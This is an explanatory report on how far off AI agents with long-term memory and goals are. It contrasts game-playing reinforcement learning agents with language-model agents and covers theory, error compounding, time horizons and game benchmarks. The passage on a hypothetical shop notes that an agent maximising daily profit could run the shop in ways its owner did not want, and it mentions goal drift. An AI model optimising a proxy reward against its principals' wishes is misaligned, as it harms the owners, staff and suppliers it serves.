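# AI agents with long-term memory and goals: how far off they are, and what separates them from agents in video games

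## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action and seeing the result. A program that plays *Ms. Pac-Man* from the picture on the screen is an agent, and so is a language model that reads a bug report, edits the faulty code and runs the tests. For most of the 2010s the best-known agents played games. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built systems that mastered Atari titles, chess and Go, where the rules are fixed and every match ends with a result. Since about 2023 developers have also built agents around large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to work with files, websites and email.

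Many commentators hold that agents that remember over long periods, pursue goals and act in the real world are still far off, and that the agents that do work are in bounded settings such as video games. For example, ZDNET's *True agentic AI is years away*, an article for business readers from about January 2026, called the agents then on sale simple automations. ZDNET said a true agent would have to operate over long time spans with broad goals, use tools, constantly store and retrieve data and, hardest of all, set new goals and strategies from scratch. It thought two things were missing: memory, and a way to build agents with reinforcement learning (training by reward). Reliable agents were "another five years" away on an optimistic estimate.

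ZDNET's main argument contrasted games with offices. DeepMind's AlphaZero could master chess because the rules are exact and the whole board is visible, and nothing similar is true of billing disputes or customer service calls. The five-year figure has much weaker support, since it extrapolates from the time between the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and ChatGPT in 2022. But the argument does not depend on the date, and people close to the research still make a version of it. In the October 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Javed maintain that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so agents must keep learning in it.

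The claim combines three statements, and each needs its own test.

- **Boundedness.** Agents work only in environments with fixed rules, a limited set of actions and effects that stay inside. To test this, researchers have to put agents to work elsewhere and measure how well they do.
- **Memory.** Agents lack long-term memory. The test is whether something an agent met in one session is available, and useful, in a later one.
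- **Goals.** Agents do not pursue goals over long periods. Here the test is a long run, in which researchers look for goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned goal.

An agent can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a customer service agent may change real bookings but forget every caller. An agent that keeps notes on a video game remembers a lot, but it can act only inside the game.

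*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots are now on sale for $20 a month and can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's rival agent, Muse, can also reach a user's email, logins and calendar, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026). Agents therefore have access to the world in December 2026, so "distant" can only refer to their competence, meaning how reliably they work, for how long, and whether they improve with practice.

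### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, which in *Ms. Pac-Man* is roughly the picture on the screen. In that game, an *action* is a push of the joystick, and the *reward* is the points that follow. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It is written π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s.

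At the start of training the policy is close to random. The agent plays, the training program records which actions led to points, and it adjusts the policy so that those actions become more likely. Nobody supplies the correct moves. The designers supply only the reward, and the agent has to discover by exploring what earns it. Training aims at a policy that makes the expected total reward as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less:

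J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over many games, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that determines how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps 37% of its value, and one a thousand steps away keeps about 0.004%. Atari agents typically make about fifteen decisions a second, so a thousand steps is just over a minute of play.

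Games suit this method well. An episode, meaning one complete attempt from a set start to success, failure or time-out, takes minutes. The game then resets easily to its starting position, and the agent can try again, millions of times if necessary. The agent stores what it learns in its weights, the adjustable numbers inside its neural network. Designers usually stop the training before they put the agent to use, so it no longer learns as it plays.

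### Agents built around a language model

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes part of an agent when developers add a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools such as a web browser. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides the arrangement into six parts: a task, with its constraints and permissions; a model, which makes the decisions; the harness; a workspace of files, applications and records; an outcome; and a verification step, which compares the outcome with the task. The model and the harness together make up the agent.

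In each turn of the loop, the harness assembles a text from the task, the latest observations and whatever it has kept from earlier steps. The model reads the text and proposes an action. The harness carries out the action in the workspace and adds the result to the text for the next turn.

A harness can be very small. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) used one that puts the task in the first message, lets the model issue one typed command at a time, and appends each command and its output to the conversation. Given a bug to fix, the model might list the files, open one, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again, until it submits the corrected code. Researchers normally run such experiments in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain the effects of whatever runs in it. If they connected the same loop to a live mailbox,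 any emails the model sent would really go out.

Because an agent's performance depends so much on its harness, any test of an agent tests both the model and the harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. An agent's failure may therefore reveal little about its model.

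A game-playing agent acquires its goal through the reward used in training, whereas a language-model agent gets its goal from its instructions, and the user can replace it at any time. The training methods overlap, though. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) says that reinforcement learning made agentic models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 possible. Reinforcement learning, one of the two ingredients ZDNET described as missing, was therefore already in use when ZDNET's article appeared. The article acknowledged its use for reasoning and called for extending it to sustained activity. These models mostly do not learn after release, because their weights normally stay fixed while they work, however much experience they accumulate.

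### Long context, long horizon and long-term memory

Chen and colleagues distinguish long context, long horizon and long-term memory, which writers on agents often use interchangeably. Long context is a property of a model, whose context window sets how much text it can take into account at once. A long horizon is a property of a task that needs many dependent steps, whether or not the record of those steps fits into one window. Long-term memory is a property of a whole system in which information from one step or session stays available in later ones, stored in notes, a database or the model's weights.

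Each can occur without the others. Meta's web page *Muse Spark 1.3* lists a long context window for the language model of that name: a million tokens (word fragments), or about 750,000 English words, which is longer than *War and Peace*. On MRCR, a test of finding a particular passage among similar ones in a very long conversation, the model scored 98.1 at lengths above 512,000 tokens. Its predecessor scored 55.5, so a model can accept a long text and still use it poorly. Answering one question about such a text has a very short horizon, because it takes only a single call to the model, and the model keeps nothing for the next conversation.

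A system can work over a long horizon with a tiny context, as Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model received only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

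To avoid errors, the system sampled several answers at every step and accepted one once it was three votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and faces a single rival answer, the right answer wins with probability p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³). At one error per thousand answers, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a billion steps, provided the errors are independent. They were not entirely independent. Answers that were too long or badly formatted tended to be wrong together, so the system also discarded those. It completed the puzzle without a mistake, but the researchers had supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested execution but not planning.

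Models can also do real software work with a short context. In one experiment, Belcak and colleagues made the model start afresh after every command, with only a short written summary of its progress. This is an extreme form of compaction, which replaces a long working history with a shorter version. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol still solved 82.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from public code projects, compared with 84.4% when it had its full history. But summaries lose information. Belcak and colleagues note that if an agent has to recall the result of an early coin toss out of a great many, compaction will eventually make it fail, unless the harness keeps a complete record that the agent can search.

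Long-term memory by itself is the most ordinary case. Chen and colleagues mention systems that only store a user's preferences between short, unrelated interactions. An assistant has long-term memory in this sense if it remembers in March that a customer asked for an aisle seat in January, even though booking a seat takes few steps and little text.

By that definition the memory part of the claim is false, since a harness that keeps notes is enough. Downes (2026), in *What is agent memory?*, objects that human memory works quite differently, because a person's brain never stops learning and the human counterpart of an agent's notes is a Post-it or an alarm clock. In Downes's view, agents lack something closer to continual learning, which means getting better at tasks through experience after training, without losing earlier skills. The memory part of the claim is serious only if "memory"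 has this stronger meaning, or if the claim is that the notes work badly.

The goals part of the claim also has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, an agent keeps to a goal that someone else has set. Xu and colleagues distinguish work that is finished on delivery, such as a corrected piece of code, from a responsibility that stays open while other people respond and circumstances change. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues write in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) that deployed agents still act within an episode and leave the user to start the next one. In the strong form, which ZDNET demands, an agent sets new goals from scratch. An agent could be a very useful employee without doing this, and some employers would not want it to. Completing many steps is not enough for either form, because in the Hanoi experiment no call to the model had any aim beyond its own move.

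### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can explain why a method that works in a game should fail outside it, but it rarely predicts how large the effect will be for a particular system. Experiments in video games are better at isolating causes, because researchers can reset the game, repeat a run many times and remove one component, such as the agent's notebook, to see what it contributed. The results may not carry over to an office.

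Benchmarks of computer work resemble office work more closely, but their scores are only as reliable as the programs that grade them. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench reflected weak tests or leaked training data, so audits of benchmarks also count as evidence. They are similarly cautious about the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Researchers still dispute whether this measure holds for messier work in real use.

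Controlled experiments on memory and on goal-directedness (the degree to which a system's behaviour is explained by its using its abilities to bring about a particular outcome) test those two parts of the claim most directly, but they are short compared with a year in a job. Longer trials are far less controlled. Nijkamp and colleagues ran an agent for ten days, with a person attending once a day, while it reproduced a published machine-learning result. The agent's context was reset 47 times, and it resumed from its files with no change to the model's weights. They call this "an existence proof rather than a benchmark", which is true of most single trials, because one success shows that something is possible but not how often it would succeed.

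Incident reports have the same limit. They show that an agent did something outside its test, but they usually omit the number of uneventful runs, which is needed to calculate a frequency. Robots and driverless cars show how much harder the work becomes when mistakes have physical consequences and nobody can reset the scene. Forecasts are the only evidence that directly addresses how far off these agents are, and they depend on how each forecaster interprets the other evidence.

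## Theory: how acting in the world differs from playing a game

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

(S, A, P, R, γ)

S and A are the sets of possible states and actions, R is the reward, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The new element is P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that helps predict the future.

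A shop in a video game can fit this description exactly. Suppose the shop sells three products. Each morning the player chooses one of ten prices for each product and orders between 0 and 20 units of it. The state consists of the date, the cash in the till and the stock on the shelves. P is in the game's code, which draws the day's customers at random from a fixed distribution, and the reward is the day's profit. The complete list of possible actions each morning has (10 × 21)³, or about 9.3 million, entries.

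Many games hide part of the state. If the player cannot see how much customers like each product, the task becomes a partially observed MDP (POMDP). This adds a set of possible observations and a probability O(o | s′, a) of seeing observation o after action a has led to state s′. The agent now has to keep a belief b(s), which is a probability for every possible state, and revise it after each step:

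b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives how probable each state is after the action, and the factor in front gives more weight to states that fit what the agent then saw. For example, if jam sells out at a high price, states in which customers love jam become more probable. An agent that sees only part of the state needs to remember its history, or a summary of it such as b, while one that sees the whole state can act just as well without it.

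### From the game's shop to a real one

A real shopkeeper also sets prices and orders stock, but nobody can list every action in the set A. The shopkeeper might haggle with a supplier, stay open late, hire a cousin or sign a ten-year lease. Language models have made this less of an obstacle than it was for game-playing agents, because an agent that writes emails and runs commands can attempt most of what an office worker does at a computer. But it still has to find the useful action without a list of options to choose from.

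The score is a bigger problem. In the game, profit is the goal because the designers made it the reward. A real owner also wants customers to come back, staff to stay and the tax return to be correct, and the till records none of this. Cleaning the shop less often raises this month's profit, but the harm appears months later, when it is hard to separate from the effects of everything else. An agent that maximised daily profit might therefore run the shop in a way its owner did not want.

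Observations are also less complete and less reliable than in a game. The stock system may list twelve jars when a thief has taken two, and a customer who leaves without buying rarely explains why. A POMDP can represent hidden facts like these, but the belief b is defined over a list of possible states, and nobody has such a list for a street with competitors, landlords and weather.

Fast simulation and easy resets matter mostly for learning. If the game simulates a day in a hundredth of a second, an agent can play a million days in under three hours, compared with about 2,700 years in a real shop. The game can also replay the same Tuesday, with the same customers, at a different price. A real shopkeeper gets each Tuesday only once, so they never learn what the other price would have earned, although a chain with many branches can try several prices at once.

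The formulas above treat P as fixed, but for a real shop it changes. Suppliers close, governments change taxes, and customers who notice that the shop marks down its bread at five o'clock start coming at five. In that last case, the agent's own policy has changed the rules it learned.

An MDP represents lasting harm within the transition function P, as states from which no action leads back, rather than with a separate term. A game-playing agent can go bankrupt thousands of times while it learns what causes bankruptcy, because the game restarts each time. The owner of a real shop cannot afford to learn this way, and part of the loss would fall on staff and suppliers who do not appear in the reward function R.

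Most tasks have some of these properties but not all. Programming is ordinary work, but a coding agent can restore an earlier version of a file and rerun the tests as often as necessary. Because software shares several of the features that make games easier for agents, success at programming is weaker evidence than it seems that agents can work outside bounded settings.

### Learning from the world instead of a simulator

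Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that game-playing agents never moved from simulations to reality because simulations are "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards", while real problems are open-ended and have many ill-defined rewards. Hidden information alone is not the barrier, since agents have equalled or beaten people at poker and *StarCraft II*, which hide information from the players.

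Language models can handle many kinds of task because they learned from human text and human ratings. But Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained on people's judgements cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They propose that agents learn from the consequences of their own actions, in a stream of experience that lasts for months or years. The reward would come from measurements such as profit, exam results or heart rate. A user would state a goal, and a neural network would combine measurements into a reward for that goal, then adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user was. An agent in a shop might start with profit and learn from the owner's complaints to give more weight to returning customers.

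Silver and Sutton think today's technology is a strong enough foundation for agents with long-term memory and goals, so they do not think such agents are far off. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs, generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker is exact, and the agent can consult it millions of times without doing harm, so AlphaProof is evidence about learning from experience in a closed setting. Correcting a bad reward by trial and error also works only if the errors are survivable. Silver and Sutton accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act over long periods, and that real trials, such as those of a new drug, take time however clever the agent is.

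### Agents inside the world they act on

Demski and Garrabrant (*Embedded Agency*, 2019) think the usual theory goes wrong earlier, when it separates the agent from its environment. They compare two imaginary agents. The first, Alexei, plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. For him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

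Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, and because she is smaller than that world, she cannot store an exact model of it. She and the rest of the world can affect each other in ways that bypass any fixed set of inputs and outputs. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can change herself, and she has to make sure the changes do not undermine her goals.

Alexei's mathematical counterpart is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations count for more. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, and the theory requires the agent to be larger than anything it acts on. Proofs that AIXI acts well also assume *realizability*, meaning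 that the true environment is among those the agent considers. Without that assumption, Demski and Garrabrant note, an agent's beliefs can swing back and forth forever, and it may get causes wrong. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since tried to define precisely how AIXI fails as an embedded agent and to prove that these failures occur.

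An agent in the shop game cannot damage its own code by placing a bad order, but an agent in charge of a real shop runs on a computer service that the shop pays for, and its notes are in files that the staff can edit. If it cancels the wrong subscription to save money, it switches itself off. Its predictions can also change the events they describe. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping a road that is still being built, while the builders read the map and build the road differently to prove it wrong. If the shop's agent announces that bread will run out by noon, customers will come early and the bread may be gone by ten.

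These are real gaps in the theory, but Demski and Garrabrant do not measure how much they hurt a working agent's performance. People are embedded too: a human shopkeeper is smaller than the world and has no complete list of hypotheses, yet many shopkeepers make a living. Embeddedness alone therefore cannot explain why an agent should do worse than a person at the same job, though it does explain why a proof that an agent will do well in a game does not guarantee that it will run a shop well.

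### A world too big to finish learning

Javed and Sutton argue that agents should keep learning because the world is much larger than they are. Under their *big world hypothesis*, an agent lacks the capacity to learn the best policy for every situation. It does better to keep an approximate policy that suits its present situation and revise it as things change, which researchers call *tracking*. For example, an agent that can store only one season's pattern of demand should relearn the pattern in autumn instead of storing an average of summer and winter.

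Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, gave the hypothesis a mathematical form. They represent the agent as a small program running inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell turns black or white according to a simple rule about its neighbours. They proved that the agent's situation is equivalent to a POMDP with infinitely many states, whatever the agent's size. Since the Game of Life is a simulation, a simulated world can be big in this sense too. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes building more simulators of this kind, in which extra capacity always helps and the best agent of finite capacity never stops learning.

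Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, in the setting they construct, any agent that stops learning performs below its best. They measure performance by *interactivity*, which rewards behaviour that keeps becoming more complex while remaining predictable from past experience. This comes close to rewarding continued learning by definition. A shop on a quiet street could make money for years with a fixed policy. How much an agent loses by no longer learning depends on how fast conditions change, and the theorem does not give the size of that loss.

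Their experiments are more directly relevant to current systems. Deep nonlinear networks, which include today's language models, struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more as they grew. This is reason to doubt that continued training will automatically produce an agent that keeps learning. But an agent can also adapt without changing its weights. Silver and Sutton count adaptation within the context as learning, so notes about autumn demand might be enough for the shop.

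### How errors compound

Long tasks are difficult even when the rules are stable and the agent knows what to do. Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the whole task, the chance of success is pⁿ. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for n gives

n = ln s / ln p

At p = 0.99, an agent errs about once in a hundred steps. It has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps (0.693 / 0.01005), but only about one chance in 23,000 of finishing a task of 1,000 steps. At p = 0.999, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 693 steps.

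Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to time. The data came from METR, a research organisation that measures how AI performance falls as tasks get longer. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies when things fail, calls this chance the *hazard rate*. If it is constant, success declines like radioactivity:

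S(t) = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as its half-life. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate q as T₅₀ × ln q / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. An agent that completes a day's work half the time may therefore be dependable only for jobs of a few minutes.

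Ord's formula fit METR's data moderately well. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, for which the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the measured value was 15. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while Ord's formula makes them three times shorter.

People did not fit the formula. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, it would fall to 0.4% on twelve-hour tasks, but it was still more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though combining people of different abilities in one curve could produce the same pattern.

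### Steps are not independent

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t / c)ᵏ)

The constant c sets the time scale, and k determines how the hazard changes. A value of 1 makes it constant, and a lower value makes it fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The difference is large at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the two formulas give these horizons:

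| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts the 99% horizon about twenty times further out. The data are insufficient to show which curve is right, so Ord now regards the 99% horizon as very uncertain, even though much useful work requires at least that level of reliability.

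A falling curve also does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task. Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve compares different tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, each with its own constant hazard. At long durations, nearly all the successes come from the easy tasks, so the hazard appears to fall even though it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that the same curve can fit a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

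Zhao then tested whether a step is equally difficult in short and long tasks. The task was a chain of small calculations in which each result fed into the next, and the first 24 steps of the 48-step version were identical to the 24-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, ran each version 800 times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 runs of the 24-step version, but in only 573 runs of the 48-step version. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps.

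So p can vary for the same step. Most of the loss on the first model, and about half on the second, came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A harness may reduce this loss by showing the model only what the current step needs, as Meyerson and colleagues did in the Towers of Hanoi.

An agent's own mistakes can also lower p. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, the model looked up the number for a given word and added it to a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but for the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

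To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models handled long correct histories better, but errors in the history still made them do worse. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did no worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Compounding errors of this kind therefore depend on the model and how it is run, and training can prevent them.

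### Small gains and repaired mistakes

Sinha and colleagues emphasise that the formula pⁿ also gives reason for optimism. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step looks trivial on a single-step test, but it lets a model complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. The researchers tested how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. But running a shop requires many different kinds of decision, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well at their task is necessary but not sufficient for completing long real-world tasks.

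Agents can also repair mistakes, which the formula leaves out. If an agent catches and corrects a fraction c of its errors, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, the agent is effectively 99.9% reliable at each step, and the number of steps over which it has a 50% chance of avoiding a lasting error rises from 69 to 693. METR read transcripts of 63 failed runs and found that newer agents were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. The agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information themselves. A second agent can do some of the checking. In Nijkamp and colleagues' ten-day trial, separate reviewing sessions produced seven critical findings in 30 reviews.

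An agent can repair a mistake only if it notices the mistake and can still undo it, which is easier in a game or a code project than in a shop. An agent running a shop that orders 500 jars instead of 50 can correct the order before the lorry leaves, but it cannot recall an email that sends one customer's address to all the others.

On the other hand, a shop does not fail whenever its manager makes a mistake. If the agent makes 50 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes an error every two days on average. The total cost grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and may be acceptable if each error costs little. The exponential formula still applies to errors that would close the shop. If one decision in 10,000 is ruinous, the same agent has an even chance of ruining the shop within 139 days, however well it handles the rest.

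## Experiments in video games

DeepMind and OpenAI could train their best-known agents of the 2010s by having them play one game over and over, because a lost game can be restarted.

### Agents trained on a single game

DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network), published in its best-known form in 2015, played 49 Atari games from the picture on the screen. For each possible action, the network estimated Q(s, a), the total discounted reward it could expect after taking action a in state s, and it usually took the action with the highest estimate. Training moved each estimate towards

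r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

This is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The reward was the change in the game's score, reduced to +1, 0 or −1 so that the same settings would work for every game.

DQN practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of continuous play. On 29 of the 49 games, it reached at least 75% of the score of a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. It saw only the last four frames it had sampled, which covered about a quarter of a second, so it remembered nothing from earlier in the game. It failed to score at all in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first points come only after a long series of correct moves. DeepMind used the same network design for every game but trained new weights for each one, so the network that had mastered *Breakout* could not play *Pong*.

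OpenAI Five learned *Dota 2*, in which two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes, by playing against copies of itself. A win comes too late to teach an agent much about its early moves, so OpenAI added smaller rewards during the match, for example for collecting gold. In ten months the system played the equivalent of 45,000 years. Its network contained an LSTM, a component that keeps a running summary of earlier events. The summary lasted for one match and started blank in the next. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in a version of the game limited to 17 of its more than 100 characters. Whenever the game's publisher changed the rules, OpenAI had to adapt the network and train it further.

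DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human *StarCraft II* players later that year. It first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded matches, then improved in a league of agents that exploited one another's weaknesses, with the result of the match as its main reward. Each agent in an earlier version had played up to 200 years of the game. AlphaStar also had an LSTM, whose memory lasted for one match. DeepMind trained a separate agent for each of the game's three playable races, which have different units.

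None of these systems could play another game without new training. Even in a familiar game, shifting the colours or positions on the screen can make a trained agent useless, according to NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*. The common claim that game agents are bounded describes this generation well.

### Language models as players

A language model has some knowledge of how to play a game before it starts, because its training text includes guides and discussions. Voyager, an agent that Wang and colleagues built on GPT-4 in 2023, used this knowledge in *Minecraft*, where players gather materials and make tools in an open world. One prompt asked the model to propose the next task, given what the agent had and what was nearby. Another asked it to write a short program for the task. Voyager ran the program, returned any errors to the model and asked for a correction. Once GPT-4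 judged that a program had worked, Voyager saved it in a library, where later programs could call it.

Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier language-model agents, and it could use its library in a new *Minecraft* world. It therefore improved with practice, although the model's weights never changed. It chose its own tasks, but the researchers set its overall aim, which was to discover as many things as possible. Software described the surroundings to it in text and turned its programs into movements, so it never had to look at the screen.

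In 2025 *Pokémon* became a popular test of longer play. The player crosses a large world over dozens of hours, and the game waits for each decision. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a basic memory, images of the screen, and functions for pressing buttons and navigating, and it won three of the eight badges in *Pokémon Red*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* after about 800 hours, with far more help. According to *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025), Gemini's harness marked the squares the player could walk on and drew a map of explored areas from the game's internal data. The developer also revised the prompts during the run and sometimes gave direct instructions, such as to stay on a particular floor.

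VideoGameBench measures how models do without such help. Its test set has ten games from the 1990s, including *Doom II*, *Civilization* and *Pokémon Crystal*, and three of the ten are secret. The agent gets the raw screen and a description of the controls and objective, and it can keep written notes. Its score is the share of each game it completes, which software measures by comparing the screen with checkpoints from YouTube walkthroughs. In May 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.48% and reached the first checkpoint in only one game. It did not reach the first checkpoint in *Pokémon Crystal*, although it had finished a closely related game elsewhere with help.

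*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took nearly the opposite approach and described 12 commercial games to the models in text. In *Super Mario*, the software lists the position and size of every obstacle and keeps Mario running to the right, so the model decides only how high to jump. Many tasks cover a small part of the game, such as the first gym leader in *Pokémon Red* or 13 days of farming in *Stardew Valley*. Orak lets researchers add modules for planning or for reflecting on mistakes and measure what each contributes. Among the 15 models tested, commercial models benefited from longer sequences of modules, while open models gained little. Adding images also helped the models little.

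Text adventures do not require agents to interpret images. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025) describes a test built on 25 Infocom games, each of which can take a person more than 30 hours. An agent has 500 steps, with or without the official hints, and its complete history stays in the context window. In August 2025, models often got that history wrong. In *Zork I*, they named the wrong room as the place where they had dropped a matchbook. In *Wishbringer*, most of them could not get back down a cliff, although they only had to reverse the directions they had used to climb it. The information they needed was already in the context window, so a larger one would not have helped.

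Models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* with a harness that supplied only images. The model also beat the card game *Slay the Spire* by operating a computer, and won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which was released after its training data ended. These were public demonstrations without VideoGameBench's fixed rules, so they do not give a success rate. But a model evidently no longer needs a map from the game's internal data to finish a *Pokémon* game.

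### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Even in *Slay the Spire 2*, a model can draw on what people have written about the original. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of 135 games meant to make such knowledge useless. Each shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours, with no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to try them, work out the rules from what changes, guess the goal and plan a route to it. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Nothing moves until the player acts, because the foundation wanted to test reasoning and not reflexes.

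The games come in three sets. The 25 public games demonstrate the format. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones, so studying the public games gives little advantage.

The score measures how efficiently an agent learns. If people need h actions for a level and the agent takes a, its score for that level is

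S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The cap of 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* weights each level by its number, so level six counts six times as much as level one. The weights in a six-level game add up to 21, so an agent that matched the human baseline on the first level and then got stuck would score 1/21, or just under 5%. The overall score is the average across all games.

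An agent that finished every level but took 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, so the score is not the share of games won. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

The human baseline comes from tests in San Francisco, described in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The 458 participants came from the general public and saw each game once, without instructions. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. For each level, ARC Prize uses the median number of actions among the people who completed it. It originally used the second-best player's count, but found that one lucky early choice could determine the baseline.

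ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. A typical player does much worse. In the published records of the public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. The baseline for each level includes only people who completed it, so an agent that scores 100% is well ahead of an ordinary first-time player.

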